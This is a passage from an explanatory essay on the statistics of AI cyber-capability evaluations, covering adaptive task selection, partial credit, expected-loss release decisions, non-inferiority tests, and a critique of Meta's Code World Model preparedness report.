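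A common extension gives each task a discrimination α, which measures how sharply success depends on ability, and multiplies the information by α². Testers can also divide the information by the cost of running the task. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) chose questions by information per token from a pool of 109,564, which cut the tokens needed for a given accuracy from 141,000 to 22,000. Agent tasks also vary greatly in cost, but no security benchmark has nearly as many tasks to choose from.

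SecProbe tested the method on 353 security tasks. Luo and colleagues used six models to estimate each task's difficulty and discrimination, then tested three other models, each with two scaffolds. All tests began with the same 20 tasks. The target was a typical error of 0.15 on the ability scale, measured against the estimate from all 353 tasks.

| How the tester chose tasks | Error after 100 tasks | Error after 200 tasks | Tasks needed for an error of 0.15 |
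|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptively | 0.180 | 0.110 | 140 |
| At random | 0.240 | 0.140 | 181 |
| In a fixed order | 0.260 | 0.145 | 194 |

Adaptive testing needed 23% fewer tasks than random selection. The paper's headline figure of 29.5% comes from a different experiment, on how many tasks to generate. At 79 cents a run, using 41 fewer tasks saves about $32 per agent. Estimating the task parameters took about 4,200 runs, although those runs also measured the first six models. The errors were measured against the result on all 353 tasks, so they don't include uncertainty about tasks outside that pool.

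### Does it help with only 40 tasks?

If the tester can run all 40 tasks, adaptive selection adds nothing, since the final data are the same in any order. Its advantage shrinks as the budget approaches the size of the task set, as *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) found with interactive agents. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern on individual safety benchmarks. With about ten items, adaptive selection had 18% to 34% less error than random selection on three benchmarks. By 50 items, random selection was as good or better on five of eight.

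Matching tasks to the agent's ability can still save money when runs are expensive. Suppose 40 tasks have known difficulties that follow a bell curve centered on the agent's ability, with a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds. The 20 best-matched tasks then contain about 73% of the information in the full set, as much as 29 random ones. Running only those 20 would halve the cost and make the standard error for ability 17% larger. A real test would do somewhat worse, because the tester has to estimate the agent's ability while choosing tasks.

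Adaptive testing depends on knowing how difficult each task is, which is hard to estimate from few earlier results. On SWE-bench Verified, Bulut estimated ability from 25 adaptively chosen tasks, with a correlation of 0.98 with the full result, but had 166 earlier submissions and 500 tasks to work with. Bulut also cites a warning that even 30 test-takers are too few to estimate task parameters well, and a private security set may have had only five or ten. The method also gains less when tasks are about equally good at separating stronger agents from weaker ones, according to *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026).

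*Agent psychometrics* saves runs another way, by predicting a new agent's ability from earlier results for its model and scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, the prediction made before any testing was as accurate as an estimate from about ten random tasks. Relying on it for a release decision is risky because it could miss an unexpectedly good agent, which is what the tester most needs to notice.

Adaptive selection has a similar drawback, because it steers an average agent away from the hardest tasks. A single success on one of them may matter more for safety than a precise average score. With 40 tasks, I expect most testers would do better to run the whole set once or twice, then spend the rest of the budget on the hardest tasks and those with mixed results.

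### Partial credit

Partial credit gets more out of each run, especially when agents rarely finish, as with the step counts from AISI's attack ranges.

Zhang and colleagues divided each Cybench task into a series of questions. For the login puzzle MOTP, the agent must identify the file containing the credentials, the file containing the bug, the vulnerable operator, the type of value that bypasses the check, and finally the flag. GPT-4o named the wrong file for the bug but got everything else right, including the flag, so it scored four out of five.

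Ranking models by partial scores put a different one first than ranking them by flags. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest subtask score, 46.8%, compared with 43.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without the subtask questions, o1-preview solved 10% of tasks and Claude solved 17.5%. The questions also change the test, because asking which file contains a bypass reveals that one exists. Agents had up to five steps for each question, compared with 15 for a whole task without questions. GPT-4o solved two more tasks with the questions than without them, while Claude solved one fewer.

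As with the steps of an attack range, a run's subtask answers depend on one another, so together they count as one observation.

A partial score can also reward work that has little value. SecProbe gives each repair up to 100 points, but the vulnerable programs average 44.5 before repair, mainly because they still work. The best average after repair was 76.4, so agents achieved at most 58% of the possible average improvement. Kimi K3 had the highest average with both scaffolds, while GLM-5.3 had the most complete repairs. Complete repairs are usually more important to a defender, because a typical task has six attack paths and an attacker needs only one left open.

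For attacks, testers should choose milestones that would be useful to an attacker even if the full attack failed, such as obtaining a working password. They should also publish the rate of complete successes alongside the partial score.

### A protocol to fix before testing

Testers can avoid many of these problems by writing down four decisions before the main runs begin:

1. State the claim in one sentence, including the model, scaffold, budget and safeguards. Say whether it concerns these tasks, similar tasks, or the model with any scaffold.

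2. Choose the smallest effect that would change the decision. This can alter the size of the test a lot. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed comparisons on SWE-bench Lite with only some of its tasks. With a threshold of zero, even 95% of the tasks left too many comparisons unresolved, but with a threshold of 10 points, 35% were enough.

3. Set the numbers of tasks and runs, using a small pilot to estimate the variances. For the paired comparison with ω = 0.25, 40 unrelated tasks with five runs per agent can detect a 15-point gap. A 10-point gap needs about 61 tasks with 12 runs, or 78 with five. If the budget can't cover this, narrow the claim before spending it. Don't stop early just because the result has become significant, since repeated checking produces extra false alarms.

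4. Specify the analysis. Name the main score, the main comparison, the interval or test, and the treatment of related tasks. Decide how to count refusals, broken tasks and copied flags, and which results would be inconclusive. Label any analysis added later as exploratory.

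## How should a deployment decision use so uncertain a result?

Even a well-planned test can be inconclusive, and the developer still has to choose between releasing the model as it is and adding safeguards first. Suppose the developer wants safeguards on any agent with a true success rate above 50% on some kind of task, and an agent solves 4 of 12. An agent with a true rate of exactly 50% would solve 4 or fewer 19% of the time, so the result doesn't show whether this agent's rate is above 50%. A developer who adds safeguards only after a significant result would release this model without them, whether a mistake meant a minor nuisance or a disaster, because a significance test doesn't account for how harmful an error would be.

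### When one error costs more than the other

Let p be the probability that the agent is above the threshold, and suppose that wrongly clearing a dangerous model costs R times as much as putting needless safeguards on a harmless one. If needless safeguards cost 1 unit, the expected losses are:

Clearing the model: p × R

Adding safeguards: 1 − p

Safeguards have the lower expected loss once p exceeds 1/(1 + R). If R is 20, the cutoff is 1/21, or 4.8%.

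The Beta posterior introduced earlier gives p. With a uniform prior, an agent that solves 4 of 12 tasks has a 13% chance of a true solve rate above 50%, so it needs safeguards. An agent that solves 13 of 40 has a 1.4% chance, so the developer can clear it. The scores are almost the same (33.3% and 32.5%), but the smaller test leaves a much higher probability that the model is dangerous.

The table shows the lowest score that calls for safeguards at different cost ratios:

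| Cost of wrongly clearing a model, relative to needless safeguards | Cutoff for p | Out of 12 tasks | Out of 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 7 | 21 |
| 5 times | 16.7% | 5 | 17 |
| 20 times | 4.8% | 4 | 15 |
| 100 times | 1.0% | 2 | 13 |

A one-sided significance test would require 10 of 12 or 26 of 40 to show that the rate is above 50%.

Nobody knows the cost ratio precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough. A score of 4 out of 12 justifies safeguards at any ratio above about 6.5, while 13 out of 40 justifies them only above about 72. Anyone whose estimate lies between those numbers would add safeguards after the first score but not the second.

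The developer can also use the calculation to decide whether more testing is worthwhile. After 4 successes in 12 tasks, it could keep the safeguards on and run 28 more. The total would have a 57% chance of being 14 or lower out of 40, which would clear the model. The extra tasks would cut the expected loss from 0.87 to 0.40 units, so they are worth running if they cost less than about half as much as needless safeguards.

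The harm from unneeded safeguards and the harm from missing ones both depend on the release. Safeguards that block hacking also block people who want to find and fix flaws in their own software. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that companies must weigh these benefits to defenders. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) notes that a small private release may pose much less risk than a large public one. The ratio of harm from missing safeguards to harm from unneeded ones should be especially high for a model with downloadable weights, because the developer can't recall the copies.

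Safeguards may also fail. If they prevented only 80% of the harm, the cutoff at a ratio of 20 would rise from 4.8% to 5.9%.

### How much does the prior matter?

A uniform prior gives the agent an even chance of being above 50% before the test starts. A developer with evidence from earlier models could start elsewhere, for example by adding a few imaginary results to the uniform prior:

| Prior | Chance above 50% before testing | After 4 of 12 | After 13 of 40 |
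|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 13% | 1.4% |
| Two imaginary successes added | 87.5% | 30% | 3.3% |
| Two imaginary failures added | 12.5% | 5.9% | 0.7% |
| Four imaginary failures added | 3.1% | 2.5% | 0.3% |

With a cutoff of 4.8%, the first three priors lead to the same decisions. Under the fourth, a developer would clear the model after a result of 4 of 12, but would also have cleared it without any test. Developers who hold such a prior should say what earlier evidence supports it, since their decision depends mostly on that evidence.

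Correlation between tasks can affect the decision more than the prior does. In the earlier example based on Cybench's four competitions, a correlation of 0.05 reduced 40 tasks to the equivalent of 25. With that correlation, a score of 13 out of 40 would mean about a 4% chance that the true rate is above 50%, just under the cutoff. At a correlation of 0.1, the chance would be about 7%, and the model would need safeguards.

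### "No significant increase" is not "no higher"

Developers often compare a new model with an older one that they already consider safe. A weak test can easily find no significant increase in hacking ability even when there is one. Suppose the new model is 15 points better at hacking, and the two models have the variances used in the earlier paired comparison. With one run per task, a tester would miss the increase about half the time with 40 tasks and 84% of the time with ten. A developer who clears models whenever a test finds no significant increase is therefore more likely to get a favorable result by testing less.

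A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. Medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment isn't worse than an existing one by more than a stated margin. For a hacking test, "worse" means more capable. The developer picks a margin in advance, such as 10 points, and clears the model only if the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval for the increase is below that margin. Small tests produce wide intervals, so the developer usually can't clear the model with one.

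An *equivalence test* also checks the other direction, requiring a 90% interval for the difference to lie entirely between −10 and +10 points. This helps check that a cheaper scaffold gives the same scores as an expensive one. The one-sided version is enough for a release decision, because a less capable model is not a concern there.

The next table gives the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of passing when two models are truly equal, using the same variances:

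| Margin | Non-inferiority, 1 run per task | Non-inferiority, 5 runs | Non-inferiority, unlimited runs | Equivalence, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 600 | 244 | 155 | 338 |
| 10 points | 150 | 61 | 39 | 85 |
| 15 points | 67 | 28 | 18 | 38 |

Forty tasks with five runs each are enough for a margin of about 12 points. If the new model is actually 3 points better than the old one, a test with a 10-point margin needs about twice as many tasks as it would if the models were equal, because only 7 points of the margin are left.

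Margins can also add up. If each of five new models is allowed to be 10 points better than the last, the fifth could be 50 points better than the original without failing a test. Jackson and colleagues similarly criticize company frameworks that judge a new model against existing AI systems, which they say can gradually normalize intolerable risks. Comparing every new model with the same fixed reference would prevent the margins from adding up.

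### Meta's Code World Model

In September 2025, Meta released the weights of Code World Model, a fairly small model for writing and reasoning about code. The May 2026 version of Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* concludes that the model adds no frontier risks beyond those already present, and places it within the company's "moderate" risk level. The cybersecurity part of that conclusion relies on comparisons with three open models.

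Each model attempted all 40 Cybench tasks ten times, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. Meta gives confidence intervals for its multiple-choice questions on security, but only the totals for Cybench. Treating the totals as separate samples and combining their Wilson intervals gives:

| Compared with | That model's score | Code World Model's lead (score 10 of 40) | 95% interval for the lead |
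|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7 of 40 | 7.5 points | −11 to 25 points |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10 of 40 | 0 | −19 to 19 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11 of 40 | −2.5 points | −21 to 16 points |

On these totals, Code World Model could be well ahead of any of the three, but it would still fail a non-inferiority test with a 10-point margin against each of them. A paired comparison might give a narrower interval. Given the scores by difficulty level, Code World Model and Qwen3-Coder must have had different results on at least 2 tasks and at most 18. The interval for their difference would be about 7 points either side of zero if they differed on 2 tasks, and about 21 if they differed on 18.

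The other tests add little to the comparison. On 12 private tasks that required working exploits, Code World Model and Llama each solved one, and the other two models each solved two. None of the four took over any of ten practice machines from the training site Hack The Box. Code World Model completed 41.0% of the intermediate steps on those machines. Meta calls this significantly lower than its peers, but gpt-oss-120b completed 41.9%.

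The release decision still looks reasonable, because the absolute results are stronger evidence than the comparisons. Meta's most relevant threshold describes a model that can break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without help. On the ten practice machines, the testers told the agent what kinds of vulnerability were present, and whenever it failed a step they gave it the output of a successful one, but it didn't take over any of the machines. Even if its true Cybench score were 19 points higher, it would fail more than half of the tasks in all ten attempts.

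The main weakness is that Meta didn't test versions retrained to remove safety training or improve hacking skills, because it assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models. Meta also saw models describe how to solve a challenge without carrying out the steps, possibly because of safety training. Anyone, including an expert, can download and retrain an open model, so this assumption matters more than the difference between 10 and 11 solved tasks.

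### How wide should a safety margin be?

Google comes closer to the expected-loss approach. When it decides whether a model has reached a critical level, it adds a safety margin for uncertainty, including the limits of its tests and of its analysis of possible attacks. If it can't rule out that the model has reached the level, it says so and applies safeguards accordingly. It did this when assessing how much Gemini 2.5 Deep Think could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After further analysis, it concluded that the model hadn't reached the level.

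The right margin depends partly on the number of tasks. With a uniform prior, a threshold of 50% and a cost ratio of 20, a developer can clear a model that solves up to 3 of 12 tasks, 14 of 40, or 183 of 400. These limits are 25, 15 and about 4 percentage points below the threshold. A 10-point margin for every test would be too lenient for the two smaller sets and needlessly strict for the largest.

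These margins cover only sampling error for the model as tested. Google relies on its lower alert thresholds to allow for future progress, and it may move them or test more often if models improve too fast for the existing buffer. When a model crosses an alert threshold but still seems far from the critical level, the response can include updating the threshold. That makes sense if the old tests were too easy, but developers should record the reason, because moving a threshold after seeing the result can also be a way to avoid an inconvenient warning.

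A developer needs a probability threshold to apply a "cannot rule out" rule. For example, Gemini 3 Pro failed 13 complete attacks. If the prior probability that the model was at the critical level was 20%, and models below that level never complete such an attack, the updated probability depends on how often a model at the level would succeed. If it would complete one attack in five, the 13 failures reduce the probability to 1.4%. If it would complete only one in ten, the probability is still 6.0%, which is high enough to justify safeguards if omitting needed ones is 20 times as harmful as keeping unneeded ones. This calculation supports Google's decision to keep safeguards in place as a precaution even though Google judged that the model was below the critical level.

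### Combining several weak tests

Developers rarely rely on one benchmark. The Frontier Model Forum says current best practice is to use cumulative evidence to judge whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, because a single evaluation is unlikely to settle the question. It recommends checking whether the model is much better than existing resources at particular bottlenecks, such as finding unknown vulnerabilities, developing complex malware or attacking a hardened target. But it says nobody yet knows exactly which combination of evidence is enough. Two companies could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

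Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks as such a rule. They object to thresholds that classify a model as either risky or safe, because these hide how likely each possibility is. In a Bayesian network, each uncertain quantity is a node with several possible states. Arrows show which nodes influence others, and each node has a table that gives the probabilities of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that influence it. When a new test result arrives, the network updates the probabilities of all the connected nodes.

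Their example network models phishing, in which attackers trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. It links nodes such as an AI model's language skill and the quality of email filters to the probability that an employee opens a malicious email. Where data are scarce, experts can supply estimates. The network treats each estimate as if it came from a data set, which is larger when the expert is more confident. The imaginary successes and failures in the earlier table of priors work the same way.

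A small invented network shows why the arrows matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous and an 80% chance that the testers' scaffold is good enough to bring out its full ability. A dangerous model scores low on a test 20% of the time with a good scaffold and 90% with a poor one, while a harmless model always scores low. The model scores low on three different tests, all run with the same scaffold.

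Treating the three results as independent would put the probability of danger at 1.0%. The network puts it at 3.7%, because one poor scaffold could have caused all three low scores. If wrongly clearing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as adding needless safeguards, then safeguards are warranted above a 2.0% probability of danger, and the two figures lead to opposite decisions. The possibility that the scaffold was poor accounts for 96% of the remaining probability of danger, so a fourth test with the same scaffold would help much less than repeating one test with a better scaffold.

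The proposal is far from ready for release decisions. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, that experts disagree, and that security companies' reports may exaggerate threats to create demand. Simple networks often record only success or failure at a node, which loses partial progress. There is also no standard method for turning a benchmark score into probabilities for a network. The Beta posterior can do this for a success rate on similar tasks, but the network's next link, from that rate to real-world damage, depends mostly on expert judgment. A network also can't determine how much risk society should tolerate.

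### Is sampling error the main problem?

A security expert might object that these calculations mostly address the smaller source of error. An attacker may have a better scaffold, a larger token budget, or a version of the model retrained for hacking. Google warns that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it does when assessing risk. The Frontier Model Forum says companies have no standard way to draw out these abilities, which makes their results hard to compare. The tasks also differ from real attacks, since competition puzzles give the agent an explicit goal and practice networks often have no defenders. If such differences shift scores by 20 or 30 points, a precise interval around the benchmark score is little help.

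The objection is right about priorities in many cases. The reply is that these errors add to sampling error and don't replace it. Suppose a determined attacker would get a higher success rate than the testers did, and the threshold of 50% applies to the attacker. If the attacker gains 10 points, a model with a true rate above 40% in the test is already over the threshold. With a uniform prior on the rate in the test, the probability of exceeding the threshold is:

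| Attacker's advantage over the testers | After 13 of 40 | After 130 of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | Almost 0 |
| 10 points | 18% | 0.1% |
| 20 points | 67% | 87% |

If the advantage is 10 points, the decision depends on sample size, so a developer with 400 tasks can clear the model but one with 40 has to add safeguards. If the advantage is 20 points, both need safeguards, and paying for more tasks would only make them more certain of the danger. They would do better to spend the money on measuring the advantage, for example by giving a specialist team a bigger budget and a free choice of scaffold on some of the tasks.

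Unrealistic tasks can make the estimate too high or too low. Meta says its tests left out obstacles such as monitoring software, barriers to moving between machines and responses from defenders, all of which would make real attacks harder. The tests also left out richer tools, which could make attacks easier. A developer can't assume that these errors cancel. If experts think the estimate could be anywhere from 10 points too high to 20 points too low, the developer should repeat the calculation across that range and see whether the decision changes.
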